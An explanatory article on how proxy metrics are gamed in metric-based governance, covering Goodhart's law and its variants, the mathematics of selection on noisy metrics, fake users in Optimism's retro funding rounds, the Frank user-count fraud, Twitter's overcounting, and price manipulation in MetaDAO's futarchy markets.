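# Gaming of Proxy Metrics in Metric-Based Governance, and How to Keep the Metrics Honest

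## What metric-based governance is and why its measures go wrong

In metric-based governance, a stated number decides, or largely decides, which policies an organisation adopts or whom it pays. The organisation has a goal, such as healthier patients or more useful software, that it cannot measure directly. So it picks a proxy metric, which is a measurable number that has moved with the goal in the past. Examples are waiting times, user counts and national income. Everyone can see the rule in advance, officials have less room for favouritism, and nobody has to argue each case separately. But once money or power depends on the number, people start trying to improve the number itself, and it can improve without any progress towards the goal. Social scientists have described this problem since about 1970, and mathematicians have more recently begun to work out when the harm is minor and when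 it is severe.

### Three arrangements

The most familiar form of metric-based governance is a target that a public body sets for itself or for the organisations it funds. In the early 2000s, the English health service gave every hospital trust between zero and three stars, based largely on whether it had met targets such as maximum waiting times, and rewarded or sanctioned trusts accordingly. Central banks also used targets in the 1970s, for money supply growth, to control inflation. Targets usually leave some discretion in place, because someone still has to decide what to do after a missed target, even when it leads to a dispute or a manager's dismissal.

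Retroactive funding by formula removes much of that discretion. A funder pays projects after the fact, on the reasoning that past usefulness is easier to judge than future usefulness. A published formula, called an evaluation algorithm, turns several metrics into a score and a payment. The blockchain network Optimism runs a programme of this kind. In the simplest case, the formula has one input. Suppose a fund splits $40,000 between two apps in proportion to their users. If the apps have 10,000 and 30,000 users, their developers receive $10,000 and $30,000. One more counted user is then worth about 75 cents to the developer of the smaller app, or 25 cents to the developer of the larger one, however that user came to be counted. Because the fund is fixed, this money comes out of the other developer's share.

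Futarchy would give a metric power over law. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, W, and oversee its measurement afterwards, while speculators bet on which policies would raise it. The basic rule is to adopt a new policy N when the market's estimate of welfare under N, E[W|N], is clearly above its estimate under the status quo Q, E[W|Q]. Hanson's simplest candidate for W is a discounted average, over the indefinite future, of the square root of national income. Richer versions add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. Hanson gives a possible test for "clearly" in a corporate example where shareholders bet on whether to dismiss a chief executive. The best offer to buy in the dismissal market must exceed the lowest offer to sell in the other market for 90% of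 the last week of the quarter.

The market estimates come from called-off bets. Hanson's illustration uses an asset that pays $1 if the Democrats win the 2008 US presidential election. Traders exchange it for cash on the condition that Hillary Clinton is the party's nominee. If the party nominates someone else, the trade is void and each side keeps what it had. A buyer therefore has to think only about the cases in which Clinton runs, and a price of $0.60 means that traders put the chance of a Democratic win, given a Clinton nomination, at about 60%. Party officials could compare that price with the prices for other candidates. For futarchy, replace the election result with W, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If bets that stand only when N passes trade at 0.55, and bets that stand only when Q continues trade at 0.50, the rule favours N. (Such a price estimates how things turn out when the policy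 passes, which can differ from what the policy causes, for instance if its passing is itself a sign of good times.)

Accurate markets do not fix a bad W. A trader who knows that a policy will raise measured welfare but make people worse off still profits by betting on it. Hanson argues that W can be good enough because it is easy to tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones after the fact. That seems right, since people in Sweden are on average more satisfied than people in Ethiopia. But nobody had selected those countries for their scores on W. Futarchy would choose every policy for its effect on W, and under that selection a measure that distinguishes Sweden from Ethiopia may no longer track how well off people are.

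### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The doubt is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would have explained some of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

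The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a related point since 1969. In 1976 he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the likelier it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should be monitoring. *Campbell's Law*, an article on evaluation, repeats one of his examples. If a city judges its police by the share of crimes they solve, officers fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the case. They also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for a plea bargain.

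The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, drawing on a chapter by Keith Hoskin.

The three sentences make different claims, though people use them interchangeably. Goodhart's is about prediction. A statistical relationship tends to stop holding once people use it for control, which can happen without anyone cheating or anything outside the statistics getting worse. Campbell's adds harm to the activity being measured. An unrecorded burglary distorts the crime figures, but a false confession also puts the wrong person in prison and leaves the burglar free. Strathern's version omits the statistical relationship, the harm and the word "tend", so it reads as though every target ruins its measure, which is too strong, as the mathematics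 below shows.

Goodhart also noticed that the authority that sets a target, like the people under it, has a reason to game it. Once it has announced the target, it wants to report success, and may change its own behaviour or ignore others' manipulation of the outcome. When the British government promised 100,000 coronavirus tests a day in 2020, the target at first meant tests carried out, but later meant the capacity to carry them out.

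### Four ways the link breaks

Suppose a fund wants useful apps. It cannot measure usefulness, so it pays each developer according to monthly active users, the number of distinct users counted as taking a specified action within a month. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a metric and its goal. It assumes a "regulator", here the fund, that sees only the metric and keeps whatever scores above some threshold.

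Regressional failure needs only noise. An app's count reflects both its usefulness and luck, such as a celebrity mention or a rival's outage that month. When the fund picks the apps with the highest counts, it selects for both, so the winners are on average less useful than their counts suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since no proxy is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest of the four kinds of failure to overcome, because someone who knows roughly how noisy the metric is can discount for the noise. Both are right, because the fund can't stop the highest counts from overstating usefulness on average, but it can lower its estimates to correct for this.

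Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a metric beyond the range in which anyone had checked its relationship to the goal. The fund may have looked at apps with between 1,000 and 50,000 users and found, correctly, that the busier ones were more useful. Then it starts paying large sums, and an app appears with ten million users because a phone maker installs it on every handset. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In one, the fund fitted too simple a model, and terms that were negligible at 50,000 users dominate at ten million. In the other, the process itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in any wind stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The fund can find noise in the data it already has, but a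 break outside the observed range is much harder to predict because it doesn't appear in that data.

In the causal case, the fund's own intervention weakens the link between the metric and the goal. Useful apps attract downloads, and downloads produce active users. If the fund treats user counts as a sign of usefulness and pays for advertising to increase downloads, the counts rise but the apps are no more useful. The fund has intervened on a step between the goal and the metric and cut the connection. It could also intervene on a shared cause. If large development teams tend to produce apps that are both more useful and more popular, the fund might give every app a large team. All the apps may improve, but the remaining differences in user count now come from other things, so the count is a poorer guide to which app deserves the next grant. Causal failure can therefore happen even when the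 fund understood the original relationship and its intervention improved the apps.

Adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, which they call the cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by paying for the metric, and someone finds a way to raise it that the regulator had not considered. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In the app fund, a developer could do the same by creating Sybil accounts, which are many accounts under one person's control that pass for separate people. The second version does not require payment for the metric. A developer who wants to harvest personal data, and who knows that the fund promotes apps with high counts, can build the harvesting into whichever features raise the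 count. Data harvesting then becomes connected with popularity among the apps the fund selects, even though it may have no such connection across all apps. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this version the closest to Campbell's law.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be much use, and that regressional failure does not look like what the original law was about. The first objection is fair, because breeding cobras and hiding data collection in a popular feature have little in common except that both involve a second party. The second is weaker than it looks, because Goodhart's own case probably included some regressional failure. The central banks had picked the monetary measures with the best records, which were partly due to luck, so some of the extra deterioration in those measures would have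 happened even if nobody had reacted to the targets.

### A metric with an error in it

How much harm should the fund expect? Write G for an app's true usefulness and e for everything else that moves its user count. The metric is then M = G + e. Suppose that G and e are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An app scores M = 4, which only about one in 430 would reach. Its expected usefulness is 2. The two parts have the same distribution and add up to 4, so there is no reason to credit either with more than half. In general, with both means at zero,

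E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)),

so if the error had a variance of 4, the same score would point to a usefulness of only 0.8.

This failure is purely regressional, and it is mild. A fund that pays as though M were G pays double in the equal-variance case. It still picks the right apps on average, since a score of 6 means an expected G of 3, while a score of 4 means an expected G of only 2. But the metric becomes less useful for ranking the finalists. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when both parts are normal, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as the fund becomes more selective, though extremely slowly.

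The assumption that G and e are independent is doubtful in any programme that people can game. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the two have covariance c, the goal's share of a very high score becomes (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(e) + 2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the share always positive, so a higher metric still means a better app. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25, and expected usefulness falls as the count rises. This would happen in a programme where the least useful apps inflate their counts the most, which is plausible because their developers have the least to gain from honest counting.

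Things get much worse when the error has heavier tails than the goal, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than extreme merit. Suppose the two standard normals stay the same, but one app in a hundred, chosen at random, also buys fake accounts that add 10 units to its score. An app that scores 4 still has an expected usefulness of about 2, because apps with fake accounts almost never score that low. But an app that scores 10 has almost certainly bought fake accounts, since merit and ordinary luck would produce that score only about once in a trillion apps. The fake accounts explain all 10 units, so the app's expected usefulness is 0, the average for all apps, and the fund would do better to choose the app that scored 4.

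El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more general result for power-law errors, where doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed factor. Under a normal distribution, the probability falls much faster. They assume G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. As the fund raises its threshold, the average usefulness of the selected apps first rises, then drops sharply, until the fund does no better than picking at random. Near the top, the correlation between metric and goal turns negative and can reach about −1/2.

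The sign is negative, even though bad apps don't cheat more than good ones in this model, because of a property of power laws. If an error has to be at least x, on average it exceeds x by an amount proportional to x. A poor app needs a bigger error than a good app to clear the same threshold, so when it does clear it, it tends to do so by more and rank higher.

The effect of selecting on a measure depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let both follow power laws, and when the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between measure and goal approaches 1 as selection tightens. Strathern's sentence is false in this case. A fund should therefore pick the top-scoring apps in a field where a few are thousands of times more useful than the rest and nobody can fake much.

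For the bad case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit on selectivity. If ρ is the correlation between metric and goal before anyone selects on the metric, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. A fund that wants only the top 1% needs a correlation of 0.99995. By their corresponding formula for normal errors, a fund with a correlation of 0.99 could select down to about one app in fifty billion before the metric stopped being useful. The strict limit doesn't always hold, however. In one of their examples with a power-law goal, problems began only at around one in four million, whereas the rule would have predicted one in 256.

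A high correlation in past data is thus weak evidence that a metric is safe to maximise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show this in a toy simulation of a recommendation system. They drew 100,000 settings for an algorithm that suggests content to a user, and scored each one by the true goal and by a metric that underestimated how strongly past content shapes the user's stated preferences. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the true goal was 56,539, but the setting with the highest metric score (61,099) scored only 986 on the goal.

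Heavy tails and dependence together have no floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, and yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection on the metric tightens. All it takes is that the error's tail be heavier where the goal is worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a related example in which high errors go with low values of the goal, and there the goal sinks to its minimum. (Anyone who reads the two papers together should know that they define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart effects differently.)

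These are theorems about assumed distributions. Neither paper measures the errors of a real funding programme, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list such measurement as future work. There is reason to fear the worst case for user counts, because someone who can fake a hundred accounts can often fake a hundred thousand. The milder result may be closer to the truth for metrics such as hospital waiting times, which have a natural limit on how far anyone can manipulate them.

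### Gaming, misdirected effort and drift

The four mechanisms explain how a link breaks, but a programme manager's response should depend on what people were doing when it broke.

Gaming means raising the metric without advancing the goal to match. The developer with the Sybil accounts knows that they are not real people. The fund can look for fake accounts, make them more expensive to create, and refuse to pay for the ones it finds.

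A metric can also misdirect honest effort. Suppose a developer has time for one project and can build either a pleasant app that a million people would like a little or a tool that five thousand blind people would depend on every day. The fund pays by user count, so the developer builds the app. The users are real, and the app advances the fund's goal, though less than the tool might have. An investigation would find no broken rules, and a penalty would be unreasonable, because the developer did what the fund was paying for. After a few years, people may come to equate user count with usefulness and stop noticing that the tool was never built. The fund has to fix this by replacing user count as the basis for payment, paying for something else as well, or giving the count less weight.

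Drift occurs when a metric loses its connection to the goal because circumstances change, without anyone gaming it. Suppose people start using several accounts each for privacy, or let software open their apps for them. A thousand active accounts then represent fewer people than they did when the fund wrote its formula. More fraud checks won't help, and could punish users for an ordinary change of habit. The fund needs to re-estimate what the count is worth and revise the formula.

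These can all look the same from the outside, because the count goes up and the apps don't seem any better. Goodhart's observation of 1975 suggests a way to tell some of them apart. The oil shock hit every monetary relationship, whether or not a central bank had made it a target, so the extra breakdown among the targets, apart from whatever part was luck running out, was a sign of pressure. A fund can make the same comparison by keeping an audit measure, which is a second, unrewarded measure of the same goal, and by having experts examine a few apps closely from time to time. If both measures diverge from the experts' findings, circumstances have probably changed. If only the rewarded count diverges, somebody has been working to raise it. The fund has to find out who the new users are to learn whether that person was a cheat or a conscientious developer.

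## How user counts are inflated

Anyone who counts monthly active users has to decide what to count as a user, what a user must do to be active, and how to compare one month with the next. Each decision gives developers a different way to raise the number. Whatever the decisions, the number is not a true headcount, because software records accounts and actions, and one person can have many accounts. Optimism, the blockchain network that pays projects by formula, has tried two quite different definitions since 2024, and its community has publicly argued about both.

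### User, active, month

The simplest way to count users on a blockchain is to count addresses, the strings of characters that identify accounts. Anyone can generate thousands of addresses for free. A developer can therefore add 1,000 to an app's user count by writing a bot that opens the app once from each of 1,000 addresses.

Counting addresses can also overcount or undercount honest users. Some newer wallets create a fresh address for each app, so a person who uses five apps looks like five people. Other apps submit transactions on their users' behalf, so thousands of users can share one address. In 2024, projects needed 420 distinct addresses to qualify for Optimism funding. In *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* (2024), Open Source Observer, which computes Optimism's metrics, lists shared-address apps among the otherwise strong projects that failed the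 entry rules.

A user can count as "active" after doing very little. Optimism's 2025 definition required a user to start an event that changed the blockchain's records through one of the project's contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. Claiming a free token would count as much as taking out a loan. A developer could also pay people a few cents each to visit once. These visitors would have no use for the app, but a search for Sybil accounts would not flag them because they are real, distinct people who meet the definition.

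One action can also create users for several projects. Under the method described in Open Source Observer's *S7* (2025), an address counted as a user of a project even when it reached that project's contract through another project's contract. Open Source Observer split the credit for transactions and fees between the projects involved, but describes no such split for users. Counting the user for both projects is defensible, since both served the person, but it means that adding up the users of several products doesn't give the number of people. A company with three apps and the same 10,000 customers on each would report 30,000 users if it added them up. The method also added each project's figures across blockchains, so a person who used one app on two chains counted twice unless some step removed the duplicates.

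The choice of month matters because a developer can hire a crowd for a month. The 2025 method compared each month with the one before in three ways. "Adoption" was the current figure, "growth" was any increase, with a decline counted as zero, and "retention" was the smaller of the two months' figures. Suppose an app has 1,000 real users every month, and its developer also controls 1,000 fake ones. If the fake users are active every month, they add to growth only once. If the developer rests them every other month, the app shows growth of 1,000 each time they return, though adoption is lower in the months between. Retention would stay at 1,000, so a formula that relied on retention would not reward resting the fake users.

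### The trusted users of Round 4

Optimism's fourth funding round, in 2024, shared 10 million OP, the network's own token, among 230 projects. The voters, called badgeholders, did not judge projects individually. They chose and weighted metrics from a list of 16, and ten of these relied on a "trusted user" model meant to pick out addresses that probably belonged to real people. An address had to meet at least two of five conditions as of 21 May 2024:

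- an early account on Farcaster, a social network that registers its accounts on Optimism (the cutoff was account number 20,939);
- a score of 20 or more on Passport, a service that rates addresses by their identity credentials;
- a place in the top 42,000 Farcaster users in a ranking based on who trusts whom;
- ownership of a digital collectible called the Optimist NFT;
- qualification for at least two of Optimism's four airdrops, which are giveaways of tokens to past users.

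Open Source Observer counted 83,000 addresses that passed the trusted-user model. Its co-founder Carl Cervone, in *Onchain impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* (2024), put trusted users at less than 5% of all active addresses on the networks in the round. Trusted monthly active users was the average number of distinct trusted users per month from October 2023, with months before a project's launch counted as zero. Trusted recurring users had to appear in at least three separate months. Cervone reasoned that farming by fake accounts is usually short-lived, so averaging smooths it out. This is sensible when the farmers are after something else, such as an airdrop. It would be less safe in a programme that rewarded repeated activity, because a bot can return every month as easily as it can appear once.

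The test's timing probably protected it more. The period under review was almost over on 21 May, and the final definition came out in June, so a developer who read it then could not manufacture accounts that would pass. A funder that announced the same five conditions for the following year would lose this protection.

*Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* reports that badgeholders favored metrics based on trusted users, which appeared on 92 of 108 ballots and received 44% of the total weight. Of all 16 metrics, trusted monthly active users had the highest correlation with the final payouts. Cervone, who wrote the report, called this good news because the metric was "probably one of the hardest metrics to game". But the correlation is no evidence that the users were real, since it only describes where the money went, and nobody had yet had much chance to attack the metric.

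In the voters' thread on *Retro Funding 4*, one badgeholder wrote that the model's criteria excluded many genuine users, and that daily counts mislead because people don't need most valuable apps every day. This voter gave half the ballot to gas fees, which users pay for transactions, and a quarter to a count of recurring addresses that applied no trust test. Another voter there thought fees would be harder to game than identity services. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, the official review of the round, records the opposite worry, that the model still let in bots and farmers. It concludes that future models will probably face the same tradeoff between missing real people and admitting bots.

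The review also found a problem that stricter or looser conditions would not fix. Some wallets create a new address for each app, which leaves their owners with no history, so these people looked exactly like Sybil accounts. The metric drifts as honest people switch to such wallets, and the review said this makes it questionable whether trusted user models will stay valuable.

### The argument over Farcaster accounts

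For the next programme, Season 7, Optimism replaced the five conditions with one. A project's monthly active users were now the unique Farcaster IDs linked to addresses that had used its contracts. A person who had linked several addresses to one ID counted once. Optimism's *Retro Funding* terms offered builders up to 8 million OP, paid monthly, between February and July 2025. The score combined users with transactions, gas fees and total value locked (the market value of the assets deposited in an application). Voters chose between three formulas that weighted these metrics differently.

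Cervone announced the formulas on Optimism's governance forum in *Retro Funding S7*, and a participant asked what problem Farcaster was supposed to solve. Cervone replied that a million dollars deposited by one address with no history means less than the same sum from many people with some reputation. He added that voters in the previous round had wanted user numbers to matter. Counting plain addresses had met strong pushback. He said a Farcaster account cost $7, while a new wallet address was free.

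The critic's first objection was that Farcaster accounts were easy to create. Optimism's own rules had encouraged throwaway ones, because people needed a Farcaster account to take part in its governance. The critic's team had made one for that purpose and never used it again. The second objection was that Farcaster is a specialised social network, and there was no reason to think its members were a random sample of the people who matter to Optimism. The critic asked whether anyone would accept a count of Facebook or Truth Social users as the measure. Farcaster's users might even be the least valuable ones, in which case a higher count would indicate less value.

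Coverage was thin. In January 2025, projects that had received Optimism grants had more than 8.8 million active addresses but only about 150,000 Farcaster users. Cervone answered that the low total didn't matter, because the formula rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, and only the distribution between projects counted. Rescaling deals with thin coverage, but it doesn't correct for coverage that varies between projects. If a trading app and a social app each have 10,000 real users, and 1% of the traders and 10% of the social app's users have linked Farcaster accounts, the counts are 100 and 1,000, and the social app is still ten times ahead after rescaling.

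Cervone also posted a chart in which Farcaster users and active addresses were strongly correlated across projects, apart from a few outliers. The correlation doesn't prove that Farcaster users are a good measure of people, because the forum had already rejected addresses as a bad one. Cervone said the choice of metric made a big difference for the outliers, which are where a funder would expect to find either a gamed count or an unusual audience.

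Another participant used a separate address for every service, including Farcaster, for privacy and security, so the metric would have missed them. Someone else suggested counting addresses linked to accounts at large exchanges or to identity-checked payment cards, though few people hold such cards. Cervone did not defend Farcaster IDs as a good proxy for human users, and asked for help finding a better one or phasing the metric out. He said user numbers had the lowest weight overall, which the critic put at 10% to 25% of a project's score.

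The critic was right about representativeness, and Cervone was right that paid things are harder to fake than free ones. But how much protection does a $7 price give?

### The attacker's sum

In a hypothetical example, a programme pays out $100,000 a month and divides 25% of it ($25,000) among projects in proportion to their share of users. One project has 1,000 of the 10,000 users, so it receives $2,500. Its developer then adds 1,000 fake users. The project now has 2,000 of 11,000 users and receives $4,545, about $2,045 more a month, and the other projects together receive that much less.

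At $7 each, the fake users cost $7,000. The developer loses $4,955 if the programme stops after a month, breaks even during the fourth month, and is $5,273 ahead after six months. Season 7 ran for nearly that long. The Farcaster registration fee covers a year, so the developer would pay it only once in that time.

For any number of fakes f, the monthly gain in this example is

$22,500 × f / (10,000 + f).

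The first fake user earns the developer $2.25 a month. Later ones earn less because they increasingly dilute a pool that the project already dominates. If each fake costs $7 and earns for six months, the developer profits most with about 3,900 of them.

The price of $7 was out of date when Cervone quoted it. *Behind Farcaster*, a 2026 measurement study of the network by Ye, Yang and colleagues, shows that the registration fee was $7 only from October to December 2023. The fee then fell to $5, to $3, and in August 2024 to $2. The study estimates that transaction fees added about 20 cents per user. In 2025, *Storage Redenomination*, by v, danromero and colleagues, proposed a further cut to 20 cents from July, because about half of new users gave up at the payment screen. The long-term aim was 5 cents, roughly what an app pays to verify a phone number. The proposal also called for reducing the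 storage that comes with an account to about an eighth. Neynar, which provides Farcaster software, has since documented allowances of about that size, so the price cut probably took effect too.

| Cost per fake user | Result of 1,000 fakes after one month | Result after six months | Most profitable number over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.00 (the forum's figure) | −$4,955 | +$5,273 | about 3,900 |
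| $2.20 ($2 fee plus transaction costs) | −$155 | +$10,073 | about 14,800 |
| $0.40 (20-cent fee plus transaction costs) | +$1,645 | +$11,873 | about 48,100 |

If fake users cost 40 cents each, a developer profits most by creating almost five times as many as there are real users in the whole programme. Someone would presumably notice that many, but a developer who stops at 1,000 still makes a profit within the first month, and the project's growth looks genuine.

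Optimism had no control over the fee. Farcaster's administrators set it, and they wanted more people to sign up. That was reasonable for a social network, but awkward for a funder relying on the fee to keep fakes out. Ye and colleagues quote one of Farcaster's founders as saying that the charge put off new users but wasn't enough to slow down spam. Attackers can also buy used accounts instead of registering new ones, or sell their fakes when the programme ends, because, as Neynar explains, owners can freely transfer an account to another address. Many accounts are idle. In spring 2025 Farcaster had over a million registered accounts but only 231,000 monthly active users, and by early 2026 Neynar's *Build where your users are* advertised more than 2.6 million accounts.

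The real programme differed from this calculation in ways that could raise or lower the value of a fake user. A fake user had no fixed dollar value, because Optimism rescaled each metric against the highest and lowest projects and then combined the metrics in a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values. A project could receive at most 5% of the total, so one already at that limit had nothing to gain. Open Source Observer (2025) reported that 200 projects had received 6.6 million OP by 1 July, with a largest award of 330,000, exactly 5%, and a median of 9,000. Most projects were therefore far below the cap and could still gain from extra users. The calculation also leaves out the risk of being caught, the small cost of keeping each fake active every month, and the boost that fakes give to the transaction count. A smaller budget also makes each fake worth less, and for Season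 8, Optimism's *S8 Retro Funding Missions* proposed up to 1.35 million OP for builders.

A rule outside the formula may have been easier to exploit. To earn anything, a project needed 420 addresses in the previous 180 days. Optimism counted only "qualified" addresses, which excluded bots, but addresses are free to create, so only the bot filter stopped a project from inflating its count. A project with 400 real addresses could reach the threshold by adding 20 fake ones that passed the filter.

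If every project in the example bought as many fake users as it had real ones, each project's share would return to its original value. The developers would together have spent $70,000 at the forum's price, and the published user count would have doubled.

### Invented customers and double-counted accounts

Companies have the same incentive when investors or buyers value them by how many users they have. The clearest case is the student-finance start-up Frank, because a criminal court has established the facts. Its founder, Charlie Javice, told two banks that Frank had 4.25 million users, and defined a user as someone who had signed up for an account and given a first name, last name, email address and phone number. Frank had about 300,000. JPMorgan Chase bought the company in 2021 for $175 million, or about $41 per claimed user and $583 per actual user.

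JPMorgan asked for proof of Frank's customer count. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison* (2025), Javice asked Frank's director of engineering to generate artificial customer data, and the director refused. She then hired an outside data scientist to do it and gave the result to a third-party vendor that both sides had agreed on. The vendor correctly confirmed to JPMorgan that the file had more than 4.25 million rows, but this didn't show that the rows were customers. The bank could have tested that by contacting a few hundred of them at random.

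To cover up the invention, Javice and a colleague also bought real data on 4.5 million students for $105,000, or just over 2 cents each. When JPMorgan wanted to market to Frank's users after the sale, she handed over bought data as though it described Frank's customers. The people listed had never signed up, but they were real and distinct, so a search for duplicates or invented people would not have exposed them.

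In September 2025, the court sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison and ordered her and her co-defendant to jointly pay about $287.5 million in restitution. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge invoked the biblical commandment of just weights and measures. Frank's definition of a user was good, and more precise than most. It failed because the person reporting the count would be paid for it, and the check covered only the size of the file.

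Twitter's errors were smaller and, by its own account, accidental. The company reported "monetisable" daily active users, the people it could show advertisements to. In March 2019 it let people link several accounts and switch between them. Twitter (2022) disclosed that from then until the end of 2021, it counted every linked account as active when someone took an action on the main one. The Irish Times' *Twitter admits overstating audience figures for three years* puts the excess over the last year of that period at 1.4 to 1.9 million, just under 1% of the total. According to Nairametrics (2022), the company had already admitted in 2017 to overcounting its monthly users by 1 to 2 million, on a base of over 300 million.

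Twitter could correct the linked accounts because it knew which they were. It could give only an upper estimate for fake accounts, despite full access to its own logs and years of practice. In the same results, it estimated that fewer than 5% of its 229 million daily users were fake or spam. Five percent would be about 11 million accounts, roughly six times the largest error it restated.

### Whether anyone can count unique people

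The dispute on Optimism's forum was partly about whether to try to count people at all. The voters who preferred fees had objected to the trusted-user test, though one of them still gave weight to recurring addresses as a sign that people kept coming back. Farcaster's critic went further, asking whether impact was anything other than economic activity. Cervone answered that many depositors are worth more than one, which is a good reason to want some measure of people, even an inexact one. But every method in these programmes uses accounts to infer how many people there are, and fails when one person has several accounts or has left no trace that would mark them as real.

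Proof-of-personhood schemes try to prevent inflated user counts by giving each person at most one credential. World, formerly called Worldcoin, scans a person's irises with a special device and checks the result against everyone already enrolled. Proof of Humanity has asked applicants for a video, a deposit and a voucher from an existing member, and lets others challenge a suspicious entry. Government documents can serve a similar purpose where people have them. All of these methods are meant to make a second credential unobtainable, whereas a person can get a second Farcaster account by paying the fee again.

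The burden falls largely on honest users. They have to enrol, which may mean travelling to a scanner or publishing their face, and they have to trust whoever runs the scheme to handle their data and decide who is a person. Some will refuse, and others can't take part. This recreates Farcaster's problem, because if enrolment is common among one app's customers and rare among another's, the count favours the first app. Privacy is easier to address, because a scheme can use cryptography to give each person a different code in each app. Each app can then recognise repeat visitors, but nobody can match the codes across apps. This would suit the forum participant who kept a separate address for every service.

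People can still lend their credentials. In the attacker's calculation, 1,000 extra users are worth $2,045 a month, so a developer could offer 1,000 enrolled people up to about $2 each to use the app once. Whether enough people would accept depends on where they live and what else they risk by lending their credential. If they do accept, even a perfect count of unique humans would include them, because the fund would be counting real people who were paid to visit.

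## How token prices and deposit totals mislead

A funder can avoid the problem of counting people by measuring money instead. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that governs shared funds or software through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain. Most DAOs have a token that trades all day, and anyone can look up the total value locked (TVL) in an application, which is the value of its deposits. Neither the token's price nor TVL depends on who is behind an account, but someone with enough money can move either, and both also change with the wider market.

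### Moving the price and moving the outcome

An attacker can manipulate a decision market through either the market price that triggers the decision or the outcome that later settles the bets. Suppose a fund will give $100,000 to whichever app traders expect to have the highest total value locked (TVL) in a month. The developer of one app can buy bets on it, which raises its forecast and may win the grant. Anyone who holds those bets can also raise the TVL itself by depositing money in the app and keeping it there until settlement day.

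Other traders can profit from undoing the first attack by selling the overpriced bets, but they have no such reason to undo the second. A trader who learns that somebody is about to park $10 million in the app will buy too, so prices in a well-functioning market will reflect the inflated total. Parking money is also cheap because the depositor gets it back. Borrowing $10 million for 30 days at 5% a year costs about $41,000, less any interest the app pays. Hanson considers it unlikely that anyone could steer a decision by corrupting the outcome, but he was writing about national income, which is far harder to move than one app's deposits.

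A DAO that makes decisions based on its own token price avoids most of the second problem, because nobody takes a later measurement. Traders end up with tokens or cash, and the tokens are worth whatever someone will pay for them. This makes the first attack a greater concern.

### How MetaDAO compares two prices

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, governs itself by futarchy and provides the same system to other projects. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* says MetaDAO's goal "is to make number go up", meaning the price of its token, META. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* put the money governed by decision markets at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each.

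Nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction, so MetaDAO imitates called-off bets with paired tokens. A trader who deposits 100 USDC, a token meant to be worth a dollar, receives 100 pass-USDC and 100 fail-USDC. If the proposal passes, the pass-USDC turns back into ordinary USDC and the fail-USDC becomes worthless. If it fails, the reverse happens. META splits in the same way. People trade pass-META for pass-USDC in one market and fail-META for fail-USDC in the other. The price in the pass market is an estimate of META's value if the proposal passes, and the price in the fail market is an estimate of its value if the proposal fails.

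The program compares the average pass and fail prices over the whole trading period. In 2024 that period was ten days, and the pass price had to be more than 5% above the fail price. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* lists a later default of three days, with each DAO setting its own threshold. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes an example proposal to cut a project's token rewards by 70%, with a threshold of 3%.

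Averaging makes a last-minute push very expensive. Suppose the fail price is steady at $1.00 and the honest pass price is $0.98, because the proposal would do slight harm. With a 3% threshold, an attacker needs a pass average of $1.03. An attacker who waits until the last of the 72 hours would have to push the price to $4.58 for that hour. Even that spike would fail, because MetaDAO also limits how fast the price that enters the average can move. The attacker instead has to hold the price near $1.03 for three days, while anyone who notices can sell.

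Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* points out that averaging prices over time gives early prices as much weight as late ones, though most of the trading may come near the end. An attacker can therefore start moving the average before anyone is paying attention, and important news on the last day hardly changes the result.

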